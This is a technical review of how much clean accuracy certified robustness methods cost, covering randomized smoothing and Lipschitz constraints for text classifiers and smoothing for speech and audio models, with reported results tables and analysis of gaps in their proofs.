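If a text has two attackable words, each with an overlap of 0.9, the product is 0.81. The correct class could lose 19 percentage points of the vote and its rival could gain 19, so in a two-class task the correct class needs more than 69% of the votes. If the overlaps are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the required margin is 1.5, which is impossible because even a unanimous vote has a margin of 1.

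The method can meet this condition on long texts because many overlaps are exactly 1. Ye and colleagues connect words through chains of synonyms and choose each word's replacements from the words connected to it. If a group of connected words has fewer than K members, every word in it gets the whole group as its replacement set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. If every overlap were 0.9, even a unanimous vote could support at most 6 attackable words, or 68 if every overlap were 0.99, and the average IMDB review has about 231 words.

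A larger K makes this true of more words, but it also puts substitutes in the copies that are more distant from the original words. The table shows the effect on a convolutional network (CNN) that classifies IMDB reviews, when the attacker may swap every word.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.9 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.2 points |
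| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.9 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.4 points |

Going from 20 to 100 replacements raises certified accuracy by almost 16 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. At 1,000 replacements, nearly every correct prediction is certified, but the copies have lost so much meaning that a third of predictions are wrong. Ye and colleagues don't report the CNN's accuracy without smoothing. Jia and colleagues' normally trained CNN reached 89% on the same reviews, so smoothing with 100 replacements probably lowers accuracy by about one point, compared with 8 points for Jia and colleagues' interval training.

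Without smoothing, BERT was 91% accurate on clean text and 20.1% accurate under an attack. With smoothing, its certified accuracy was 87.35%. Ye and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for smoothed BERT, but it can't be lower than the certified accuracy, so smoothing reduced clean accuracy by at most about 3.7 points. They retrained only BERT's top layer on altered copies of the training texts.

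### Why published figures for SAFER disagree

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results when they tested SAFER with BERT. Making the model robust lowered its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. The 96% baseline suggests that this test used Yelp reviews, since they report BERT's accuracy on IMDB only as more than 92%. On IMDB, they measured a certified accuracy of 69.2% for SAFER, 18 points below the original result.

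Much of this gap comes from the test rather than from SAFER, because interval training shows a similar gap. Ye and colleagues measured 79.74% certified accuracy for an interval-trained CNN on IMDB, while Zhao and colleagues measured 68.6%.

The main difference is the list of synonyms. Ye and colleagues counted two words as synonyms if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Zhao and colleagues used the more complicated list from Jia and colleagues, without the language model that had filtered out implausible swaps. A longer list especially hurts SAFER because it gives the attacker more words to change, which lowers ∏q, and links more unrelated words, which SAFER then mixes into its copies. Zhao and colleagues blame these unrelated words for the loss in clean accuracy.

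Both studies let the attacker change every word, so the number of permitted swaps does not explain the gap. The statistical tests may have differed. Zhao and colleagues drew 30,000 copies per text and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, while Ye and colleagues mention 1% as an example. This would probably explain at most a small part of the 18-point gap.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), adds Gaussian noise to a vector instead of swapping words at random. A shallow network in front of BERT produces the vector, and interval bounds on that network give an upper limit on how far any combination of permitted word swaps can move the vector. If that limit is no more than σΦ⁻¹(p), the radius from Cohen and colleagues' formula, the prediction is certified. Training penalizes the network whenever the limit exceeds the radius.

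On Yelp, CISS reached a certified accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 80.6% for SAFER. It classified 91.7% of reviews correctly under attack, so its clean accuracy must be at least that high. If the 96% baseline is for Yelp, CISS lowers clean accuracy by at most about 4 points there. Certified accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across four noise levels from σ = 0.5 to σ = 4, because the shallow network learns to adapt its vectors to the noise.

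### Masking words

SAFER and CISS both require the attacker's list of synonyms in advance. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* with a method called RanMASK. In each copy of the text, RanMASK replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with a mask symbol, and the base classifier labels the copy from the remaining words. The certificate covers substitutions of any word for any other, but only up to a limited number of changes.

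When a copy masks all the changed words, nobody can tell whether it came from the original or the attacked text. For a text of n words with s left visible and d changed, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The vote share of the correct class can fall by at most Δ. In a 40-word text with 4 visible words, Δ is 10% for one change, 43% for five and 49% for six. The correct class therefore needs about 93% of the votes to withstand five changes and over 99% to withstand six. Seven changes raise Δ to 55%, and then even a unanimous vote is not enough.

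RanMASK hides most of a text because lighter masking, though it preserves more meaning, gives much weaker certificates. If 20 of a text's 40 words stay visible, a single changed word has a 50% chance of being among them, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction.

Using RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the news articles in AG News against any five changed words. On SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, they certified more than half of the examples against any two. According to *MaskPure* (2024), a study of a related defense, RanMASK's clean accuracy on AG News was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked, 94.5% with 70% and 91.1% with 90%. Of these masking rates, only 90% gave a median certificate of five words.

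The certificates in this line of work also rely on an approximation. An attack can remove a copy's vote for the correct class only if the copy shows a changed word and voted for that class before the attack. The maximum loss is βΔ, where β is the correct class's vote share among copies that show at least one of the attacked positions. This share depends on which words the attacker picks, and checking every choice is impractical, so *MaskPure*, like RanMASK, uses the overall vote share instead. In the 40-word example, this lowers the vote share needed to certify against five changes from 93% to 87%. But an attacker would pick the words that most support the correct label, and copies that show those words may vote for it more often than average. In that case the approximation certifies some predictions without proof.

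### Why deletion is enough

Masking doesn't protect against insertions or deletions, because masked copies keep the length of the text. A masked copy of a 41-word text can never match a masked copy of a 40-word text. *Text-CRS* (2023) was the first to extend smoothing to these edits, by adding noise to word vectors and shuffling their positions. It certifies against one type of edit at a time, and only within limits on how far the vectors move.

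Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, calculated that the guarantee of Text-CRS, expressed as an edit distance, is zero for any text longer than two words, so they left Text-CRS out of their comparison. This assessment comes from the developers of a rival method and applies a standard that the Text-CRS paper did not adopt. Still, it means that the clean accuracy of Text-CRS cannot be weighed against a comparable edit-distance certificate.

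CERT-ED makes random copies of a text by deleting each word with a fixed probability and closing the gaps. Although it only deletes words, its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. If an attacker inserts "not" into a review and the deletion rate is 90%, 90% of the copies lose the inserted word, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original review. If the attacker removes a word instead, 90% of the original's copies also lose that word, and those have the same distribution as copies of the attacked review. For a substitution, the distributions match when the old word is deleted from copies of the original and the new word is deleted from copies of the attacked text.

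With a deletion rate of p_del, all traces of r edits disappear with probability p_del^r. Substitutions are the worst case, and they give the condition

vote margin > 2(1 − p_del^r).

This condition is the same as SAFER's, except that the deletion rate replaces the overlap. At a deletion rate of 90%, a vote of 90% to 10% certifies four edits. A unanimous vote certifies at most three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and thirteen at 95%.

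Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, after training it further on texts with deleted or masked words. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails, and LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable and satirical news. For each dataset, the table gives the best result from three deletion and masking rates. The last column shows how many edits the deletion certificate covers for the median text.

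| Dataset | Average words | Rate | Clean, unsmoothed | Clean, masking | Clean, deletion | Median edits, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87% | 88.26% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10% | 92.07% | 8 |

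Deletion lowers accuracy by between 0.2 points for emails and 5.2 points for movie reviews. On LUN, accuracy falls by less than a point, but the error rate roughly doubles, from 0.8% to 1.7%. Masking is more accurate than deletion only on AG News, which has the shortest texts. Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that the length of a short text may itself be informative, and masking preserves it.

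Mask symbols can become a problem in long texts. With 95% of the words masked, accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With the same share deleted, it was 85.6%. Both methods leave about a dozen words of an average review, and the deletion result shows that these are enough to classify most reviews correctly. The drop to 50% therefore has more to do with the hundreds of mask symbols, or with failed training, than with the missing words.

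On IMDB, the median certificate for two edits covers more than 10¹⁴ different texts. Deletion also helps against attackers who make more changes than the certificate covers. On a sample of 1,000 reviews, TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for similar ones, cut the accuracy of unsmoothed RoBERTa from 94.8% to 8.0%. The smoothed model's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 54.0%.

### Text length and type of task

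A long text usually contains more clues to its class than a short one, so more clues remain after random deletion. At a deletion rate of 95%, an average AG News article keeps about 2 words and an average email about 11. Accuracy falls by 7.1 points for the articles and by 0.2 points for the emails.

The task matters at least as much as the length. Accuracy on IMDB reviews falls by 7.9 points at the same rate, although they are about as long as the emails. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single word such as "not", which appears in only one copy in 20 at that rate. Signs of spam or a news topic tend to be spread over the whole text. At a rate of 90%, news articles keep 4 words on average and accuracy falls by 3.1 points, while movie reviews keep 23 words and accuracy falls by 5.2 points.

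Some of the loss in sentiment tasks comes from the perturbation set itself. An attacker who may insert any word can turn "I liked it" into "I never liked it", which changes the correct label, but the certificate requires the same prediction for both sentences. A classifier that gets both right therefore can't be certified on either one by any method. Synonym swaps cause this conflict less often because synonym lists are meant to preserve meaning.

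If long texts tolerate more noise, a single deletion rate for all texts is wasteful. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore increase the rate with length. A text of n words gets the rate

max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the minimum rate and k is set so that a text of average length gets the minimum. On IMDB with a minimum of 90%, k is 23. A 460-word review then gets a rate of 95%, so it also keeps about 23 words on average. Reviews of average length or less get 90%.

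This complicates the proof because inserting a word makes the text longer and slightly raises its deletion rate, so the copies have a different distribution even when the inserted word is deleted. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues calculate the largest effect this could have on the vote for any base classifier. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into length bands and uses the training data to set how many words to keep for each band.

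The comparison includes RoBERTa without smoothing. All the fixed rates and AdaptDel's minimum rate are 90%. On Yelp, the model predicts one of five sentiment classes for reviews that average 134 words.

| Clean accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed RoBERTa | 69.25% | 93.48% | 98.02% | 99.16% |
| RanMASK | 57.15% | 86.87% | 97.65% | 97.91% |
| CERT-ED | 58.57% | 88.26% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
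| AdaptDel | 56.98% | 87.99% | 97.73% | 97.88% |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.22% | 88.06% | 96.93% | 95.09% |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that the adaptive methods lose 0 to 2% of clean accuracy relative to the other smoothed models. Compared with unsmoothed RoBERTa, AdaptDel loses 12.3 points on Yelp, 5.5 on IMDB, 1.3 on LUN and 0.3 on SpamAssassin. The large loss on Yelp is plausible, since telling a good review from a very good one takes more detail than telling good from bad.

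AdaptDel+ certifies much larger radii than CERT-ED on two of the datasets, averaging 12.4 edits on SpamAssassin and 10.7 on LUN, compared with about 5 for CERT-ED on both. Its clean accuracy is lower than CERT-ED's by 0.9 points on SpamAssassin and 3.1 points on LUN. On LUN, its error rate is almost six times that of the unsmoothed model.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also split the test texts into quarters by length and compared certified accuracy within each. The adaptive methods had a clear advantage in the longest quarter of Yelp and IMDB reviews, where lengths vary most. Results were mixed for the shortest half of the Yelp reviews and the shortest three quarters of the IMDB reviews. AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of LUN, possibly because its search for the best number of words is unstable.

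The minimum deletion rate affects clean accuracy much more than the choice between these methods does. The table shows this for AdaptDel, with the average certified radius on IMDB in the last column.

| Minimum rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN | Average radius, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 69.25% | 93.48% | 98.02% | 99.16% | – |
| 50% | 67.89% | 94.64% | 98.15% | 99.32% | 0.34 |
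| 60% | 66.84% | 93.15% | 98.19% | 99.36% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 63.13% | 90.59% | 97.98% | 98.74% | 1.61 |
| 90% | 56.98% | 87.99% | 97.73% | 97.88% | 2.86 |
| 95% | 48.40% | 85.25% | 97.69% | 96.19% | 4.26 |

At a minimum rate of 50%, the smoothed model is more accurate than the unsmoothed one on three of the four datasets. Training on shortened texts may reduce overfitting, and voting can average out some errors. On IMDB, a minimum rate of 60% gives an average radius of almost one edit, and clean accuracy is only 0.3 points lower than without smoothing. Between 60% and 95%, clean accuracy falls faster, by about 2.3 points for each additional edit of average radius.

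### Model calls and large language models

Smoothing also takes far more computation than an ordinary prediction. CERT-ED and AdaptDel call RoBERTa 1,000 times to choose a label and another 4,000 times to certify it. For an IMDB review, this took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 2.9 with AdaptDel on a powerful graphics processor. RanMASK took 13.3 seconds because its copies are as long as the original text. Training on shortened texts takes relatively little computation, and AdaptDel needed less total training time on IMDB than the unsmoothed model. Lipschitz certificates for edit distance avoid the repeated calls, but so far they work only for convolutional networks.

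Thousands of calls are a bigger obstacle for large language models, which often charge for each one. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, reduced the work in several steps:

- A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of them.
- The method makes 1,000 copies in which it replaces a random share of the remaining words with synonyms, mostly from the dictionary WordNet.
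- It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
- The language model labels the copies in this group, and the majority wins.

SelfDenoise, an earlier method, masks words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. CluCERT uses a dictionary instead, which makes it about 6.8 times faster. It still needs up to 1,000 model calls to label the copies of one text, plus more to rank the words.

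With Vicuna, an open language model, CluCERT reached a clean accuracy of 91.0% on SST-2, compared with 90.4% for SelfDenoise and 84.2% for masking alone. On AG News the figures were 84.3%, 84.1% and 82.3%. Filling the gaps with suitable words therefore recovers almost 7 points on SST-2. The study doesn't report Vicuna's accuracy without smoothing, so how much accuracy smoothing loses is unknown. On AG News, all three results are well below the 92.4% that the much smaller RoBERTa achieved with 90% of words masked, but RoBERTa had the advantage of being trained on the task and on masked text, while Vicuna received only instructions.

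Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 for certification and reported an average radius of 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on math word problems. These radii are less secure than CERT-ED's because they apply to the shortened input, and a change to the original text could alter which words the language model keeps. The calculation also uses the vote share as an estimate of how often a visible change affects the answer, an approximation similar to RanMASK's.

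CluCERT's proof also does not fully cover its method. The proof assumes that a changed word has no effect on a copy in which it is masked, but CluCERT replaces the masked word with a synonym, so the attacker's choice can still affect the copy. The proof also does not limit how an attack might change which copies end up in the largest group. Until a proof covers these steps, the reported radii are better treated as estimates of robustness than as certificates.

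## How much accuracy does a Lipschitz constraint cost a text classifier?

In the only direct comparison with normal training, a Lipschitz constraint for edit distance lowered a text classifier's clean accuracy by 20 to 26 percentage points, far more than most published losses from interval training or randomized smoothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured this drop using LipsLev, the first method to compute a Lipschitz constant for convolutional text classifiers with respect to edit distance. The networks are small and read text one character at a time. LipsLev has the advantage of computing a certificate from a single ordinary prediction.

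### Measuring the distance between two texts

To calculate a Lipschitz constant, researchers must measure how much the input changes. For images, they subtract one list of pixel values from another and take the length of the difference. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this does not directly apply to text. Two texts may differ in length, and padding the shorter one with blanks doesn't help much, because inserting a character at the start shifts all the others, so almost every position differs.

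Edit distance counts such an insertion as one change, but it compares sequences of symbols, and the layers inside a network produce sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004. It is the smallest total difference between two sequences that can be reached by inserting zero vectors anywhere in either one.

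For example, inserting a zero into (3, 2) can produce (3, 0, 2), which differs from (3, 1, 2) only by 1, in the middle position, so the ERP distance between (3, 2) and (3, 1, 2) is 1. Adding the zero at the end instead would give a total difference of 3. ERP distance equals edit distance if each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the size of a vector is its largest coordinate.

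### The largest effect of one edit

The networks turn each character into a vector, slide a window of 5 or 10 characters over the text, apply ReLU and add up the results from all positions. A final layer computes a score for each class. The bound on the effect of one edit is a product of three terms:

- The embedding term M(E) is the size of the largest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater.
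- The convolution term M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the window's weight matrices. There is one matrix for each place in the window, and each character meets every matrix once as the window slides past. If there are several convolutional layers, their terms multiply.
- The output term ‖w_y − w_z‖ is the size of the difference between the final weights of classes y and z.

If g is the margin of class y over class z, the bound for two texts P and Q with edit distance d(P, Q) is

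|g(P) − g(Q)| ≤ ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M(K) · M(E) · d(P, Q).

If the three terms are 0.5, 3 and 2, the Lipschitz constant is their product, 3. A margin of 6.9 then certifies two edits, since 6.9/3 = 2.3. Dividing each layer by its own term would reduce the constant to 1 and the margin to 2.3, which certifies the same two edits.

This bound is sound for substitutions but can fail for insertions and deletions. Inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the ERP distance, yet it pushes apart characters that shared a window. Suppose a network gives "a" the value 1 and "b" the value −1. It scores each window of ten characters as the first value minus the last, or as zero if the result is negative, and adds up the scores. Positions beyond the text count as zero. The embedding and convolution terms are both 2, so with an output term of 1, one edit should change the total by at most 4. The text "ab" repeated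 ten times has a total of 20, but inserting one "b" in the middle lowers it to 12, a change of 8.

In the published tests, LipsLev never certified a larger share of texts than an exhaustive check found to be robust, so trained networks may be far from this worst case. A proof that covers insertions and deletions would still need a larger constant, which would lower the certified accuracies reported below.

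### How the constraint lowers accuracy

Normal training rewards confident predictions, and a network can become more confident by enlarging its weights. This raises the margin and the Lipschitz constant together, so it doesn't help the certificate. On the movie-review sentences of SST-2, normally trained networks had constants between 129 and 2,850, and LipsLev could not certify any of their predictions against even one edit.

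LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant throughout training. This does not change the predicted class, because all the scores shrink by the same factor. The model can still represent the same classifiers, but training can no longer increase confidence by enlarging the weights.

The sentences "It is now funny" and "It is not funny" differ by one character. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the margin for "positive" on the first and the margin for "negative" on the second can total at most 1. If each margin is 0.5, the network gives each correct label a probability of only 62%. Training therefore probably favors clues spread over many characters, even where a single short word decides the label.

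Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalizing a large Lipschitz constant in the training loss instead of dividing by the constant. The table shows the results on SST-2 with vectors measured by Euclidean length.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Weak penalty | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Medium penalty | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
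| Strong penalty | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| Division by layer constants | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The strong penalty gives the highest certified accuracy, but only because the network assigns almost every sentence the same label. A classifier that always chose the more common label would reach 55.7% on both standard and certified accuracy. None of the penalties produced a network with both useful accuracy and more than a few certificates.

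### Losses on four datasets

Dividing by the layer constants lowered accuracy by 20.6 points in this test, and by 20.5 and 26.2 points with the two other ways of measuring vectors. The error rate was 2.5 to 3.4 times that of the normal network.

These figures may overstate the loss on complete sentences. They come from 1,000 examples held out from the SST-2 training data, which includes many phrases cut from the same sentences, so a normal network can benefit from having seen phrases that overlap with the held-out examples. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' normally trained character network reached 79.8% accuracy on complete sentences, while LipsLev networks reached up to 70.0% on the SST-2 test sentences. This suggests a loss of about 10 points, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same sentences.

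Abad Rocamora and colleagues give no normally trained baseline for the other three datasets. For each dataset, the table shows the version of LipsLev with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The third column gives the share of texts for which the network correctly classified every one-edit variant.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | All one-edit variants correct | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
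|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

On AG News, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' normally trained character network reached 89.5%, so the loss is roughly 15 points. The certificates are also weak. AG News has four topics of equal size, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would have about 25% certified accuracy at any edit distance, which is more than LipsLev achieves at two edits.

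The Fake-News row covers only 50 articles because checking every variant took over 16 minutes per article. On 1,000 articles, the same version had a clean accuracy of 95.9%, so the constraint cannot have lowered it by more than about 4 points. Certified accuracy on those 1,000 articles was 88.9% for one edit, 24.1% for five and 4.3% for ten.

The IMDB figures are the least reliable. Accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. In another test on the same reviews, a smoothed version of one network scored 6.9%, although guessing between two classes should give about 50%. The 1,000 test reviews may therefore have come mostly from one class. If so, the clean accuracy of 74.57% is a poor guide to performance on a balanced set.

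### Text length, depth and speed

Longer texts are easier to certify. On AG News, the articles that LipsLev certified against one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. On SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character changes the meaning of a long text less. The network also adds up evidence from all positions, so the margin can grow with the length of the text while the bound on one edit stays the same. This may be one reason for the high certified accuracy on the long articles in Fake-News.

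Many robust predictions remain uncertified. On AG News, the network correctly classified every one-edit variant of 62% of articles, but LipsLev certified only 39%. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the certificate matches the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score changes at the fastest permitted rate all the way there. Ordinary edits rarely change the score that fast, because that would require both the worst possible character and the worst possible response from every layer.

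When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used two, three or four convolutional layers instead of one, clean and certified accuracy fell on both AG News and SST-2. The decline was smallest when they measured vectors by Euclidean length. They suspect that the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the constrained layers. Even their single-layer networks needed a learning rate of 100, compared with 0.01 for the networks trained without division.

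The main advantage of LipsLev is speed. On AG News it took about 0.01 seconds per article, compared with 29 seconds for checking every one-edit variant and 32 seconds for interval bounds. Interval bounds save no time here because they require running each variant through the first part of the network, and an article can have up to 85,686 variants. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than these methods, but their measured times give factors between about 900 and 165,000, or three to five orders of magnitude.

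For a single edit, the exhaustive check is often still the better choice, since it proves more predictions robust and need not lower clean accuracy. For two edits, the check was too slow to finish on any of the four datasets.

### Compared with randomized smoothing

AdaptDel (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues) criticizes LipsLev for having much lower accuracy and weaker guarantees than smoothing. AdaptDel's certificates count word edits, while LipsLev's count character edits, but the two can be compared. Changing a character inside a word replaces one word, and adding or removing a space splits or joins words, which takes two word edits. A certificate for two word edits therefore covers any single character edit.

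Smoothing by random deletion certifies the median AG News article against two word edits, so it protects at least half of the articles against any single character edit, while LipsLev protects 39%. Clean accuracy is 93.3% with smoothing and 74.8% with LipsLev. Only about 5 points of this 18.5-point gap come from the smoothing study's use of RoBERTa, a stronger network. The rest reflects the Lipschitz constraint, which reduces accuracy much more than smoothing does.

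Abad Rocamora and colleagues got the opposite result on AG News when they smoothed their own networks by deleting 90% of the characters. Clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 48.2%, and certified accuracy at one edit fell from 38.8% to 4.6%. But they had trained these networks for LipsLev, not on texts with missing characters, and a tenth of an article's characters is rarely enough to recognize its words. On SST-2, smoothing still raised certified accuracy from 14.6% to 22.4%, though clean accuracy fell by 11 points. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well smoothing works with a network trained for it.

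The criticism is therefore justified for the models tested so far. In exchange, LipsLev offers a certificate that takes one model call instead of thousands and doesn't depend on random samples, whereas an AdaptDel certificate has up to a 5% chance of being false. If the attacker can only substitute characters, LipsLev's certificate is also a complete proof. These advantages could matter for a service that must certify many texts with little compute, but on most tasks the present networks make too many mistakes for that.

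### Word substitutions and transformers

Bounding a network's sensitivity can work better when the attacker may only substitute words. *S-GBT* (2026) limits how much such substitutions can change the output and reports a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, so its accuracy there is at most 9.3 points below that of any baseline.

Extending LipsLev to transformers is harder. Most transformers group characters into tokens, and a single typo can change how a word is divided. Attention also multiplies its inputs with each other, so the larger the inputs are, the more a small change to one of them can change the output. No single Lipschitz constant therefore covers all inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz-constrained image networks to billions of parameters, describes the same difficulty with attention.

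In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. To bound the Lipschitz constant, they changed how attention scales its inputs, removed the normalization layers and capped the weights after every training step. The normal model predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly, compared with 21.2% for a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 and 36.5% for one with a bound of 10¹¹⁰. To match the normal model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text.

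Such enormous bounds are probably very loose. In the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the normal model. A much smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

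Even the small bounds only limit the effect of changes to the token vectors, compared position by position. An inserted word shifts every token after it, so the bounds do not certify these models against edits.

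## How much accuracy does certification cost speech and audio models?

In published tests, randomized smoothing raised the error rates of speech models by at most about 8 percentage points when the models had trained on recordings with added Gaussian noise. Without such training, one transcription system's error rate rose by as much as 53 points, though filtering out noise and combining several transcripts limited the rise to 16 points on the full test set. These tests measured the effect of noise on ordinary recordings and did not compute certificates. Certificates based on this noise would cover only changes much quieter than the noise itself.

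### Loud noise, quiet certificates

One second of sound sampled at 16 kHz contains 16,000 numbers. Suppose its root-mean-square amplitude, a measure of average loudness, is 0.05 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The recording then has a magnitude of 0.05 × √16,000, or about 6.3. Smoothing noise with σ = 0.01 has a magnitude of about 1.26, which is 14 decibels below the speech. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, the Gaussian formula gives a certified radius of 0.023, which is about 49 decibels below the speech. The model must therefore tolerate noise 54 times as large as the largest change the certificate covers.

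This gap exists because the noise spreads over 16,000 independent directions and contributes only about σ in each, while an attacker can put the whole change into the single most damaging direction. For a recording of n samples and a vote share of p, the gap in decibels is

20·log₁₀(√n / Φ⁻¹(p)).

The gap between the added noise and the largest certified perturbation grows by 10 decibels each time the recording becomes ten times longer, but it doesn't depend on σ or the loudness of the speech. When 99% of the noisy copies agree, the gap is 35 decibels for one second of audio and 45 decibels for ten. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the gap for one second only falls to about 30 decibels.

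Olivier and Raj estimate that people would typically struggle to hear adversarial noise more than 20 to 25 decibels quieter than the speech. To certify one second of speech against every change 25 decibels quieter than the speech with a 99% vote, a developer would have to add smoothing noise about 10 decibels louder than the speech. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how well it can recognize speech in noise that loud.

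### Noise on the waveform or on the features

Most audio classifiers first convert the waveform into features, commonly log-mel features, which give the logarithmic energy in several dozen frequency bands for each short slice of time. A developer can add the smoothing noise to the waveform or to these features. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two choices give different guarantees.

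Adding noise to the waveform gives a guarantee against changes to the recording. If the noise is added to the features instead, the guarantee covers only changes to the features and does not translate into a radius for the recording. For example, a tiny addition to the waveform in a nearly silent frequency band can multiply the band's energy and shift its logarithm a lot, possibly out of the certified region.

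Park and colleagues tested both on Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of spoken keywords, and ESC-50, which contains five-second recordings of environmental sounds. They scaled every recording to a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, trained the networks with added noise and used 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate. The table shows the results for noise added to the waveform. Certified accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct and have a certified radius above zero. The other columns give the median certified change in decibels below the recording.

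| σ | Keywords, certified accuracy | Keywords, median change | Environmental sounds, certified accuracy | Environmental sounds, median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 84 dB | 68.70% | 91 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 78 dB | 68.53% | 85 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 72 dB | 68.17% | 79 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 66 dB | 65.53% | 73 dB |

The study does not report clean accuracy, but it must be at least 92% for the smoothed keyword model. The quietest noise in the table is 52 decibels below the recording and probably changes few predictions. Raising the noise from this level to the loudest lowers certified accuracy by 0.2 points for keywords and 3.2 points for environmental sounds, so smoothing at these levels probably reduces accuracy only slightly. The drop for environmental sounds is about as large as the variation between runs.

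The certificates are weak, however. At σ = 0.02, the median certificate for keywords covers changes with about one two-thousandth of the recording's magnitude. All the median radii in the study equal 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can support. The vote was therefore unanimous for at least half of the recordings, even with the loudest noise, which was 34 decibels below the recording. The networks could probably withstand more noise, but the results don't show how quickly accuracy would then fall.

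A perturbation of the same radius is 7 decibels quieter relative to the environmental sounds because those recordings are five times as long. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the recording's length and loudness.

When noise of σ = 0.02 was added to the features instead, certified accuracy was 91.6% for keywords and 68.4% for environmental sounds. The figure for environmental sounds is almost 3 points higher than with noise on the waveform, but these results can't show which defense is better, because the certificates cover different changes and a σ of 0.02 is a different amount of noise on a logarithmic scale than on a waveform.

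Processing after the noise is added can reduce accuracy more than the noise itself. When Park and colleagues clipped all values to the range −1 to 1 after adding noise of σ = 0.0025, certified accuracy fell by 12 points for keywords and 15 points for environmental sounds. Recordings with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1 often exceed that range, so clipping removed the peaks of the sound itself and changed the recordings more than 200 times as much as the noise did. The certificate is still valid, but it applies to the classifier combined with the clipping step.

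### Certifying a transcript

A transcription system has no fixed list of classes, so a majority vote over whole transcripts rarely works. With noise 15 decibels below the speech, Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts from 100 noisy copies of a recording.

Olivier and Raj therefore ask only whether a transcript's word error rate is below a threshold. The word error rate is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the transcript into a reference sentence, divided by the number of words in the reference. With a ten-word reference and a threshold of 20%, a transcript passes if it contains at most one error. They prove that if the transcript of a noisy copy of the recording passes with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then it still passes more often than not after any change to the recording smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), the same radius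 as for a classifier.

The threshold treats all errors alike, although a single wrong word, such as "on" instead of "off", can reverse a command. Developers could set the threshold so low that it allows no errors, but then fewer noisy copies would pass and the radius would shrink.

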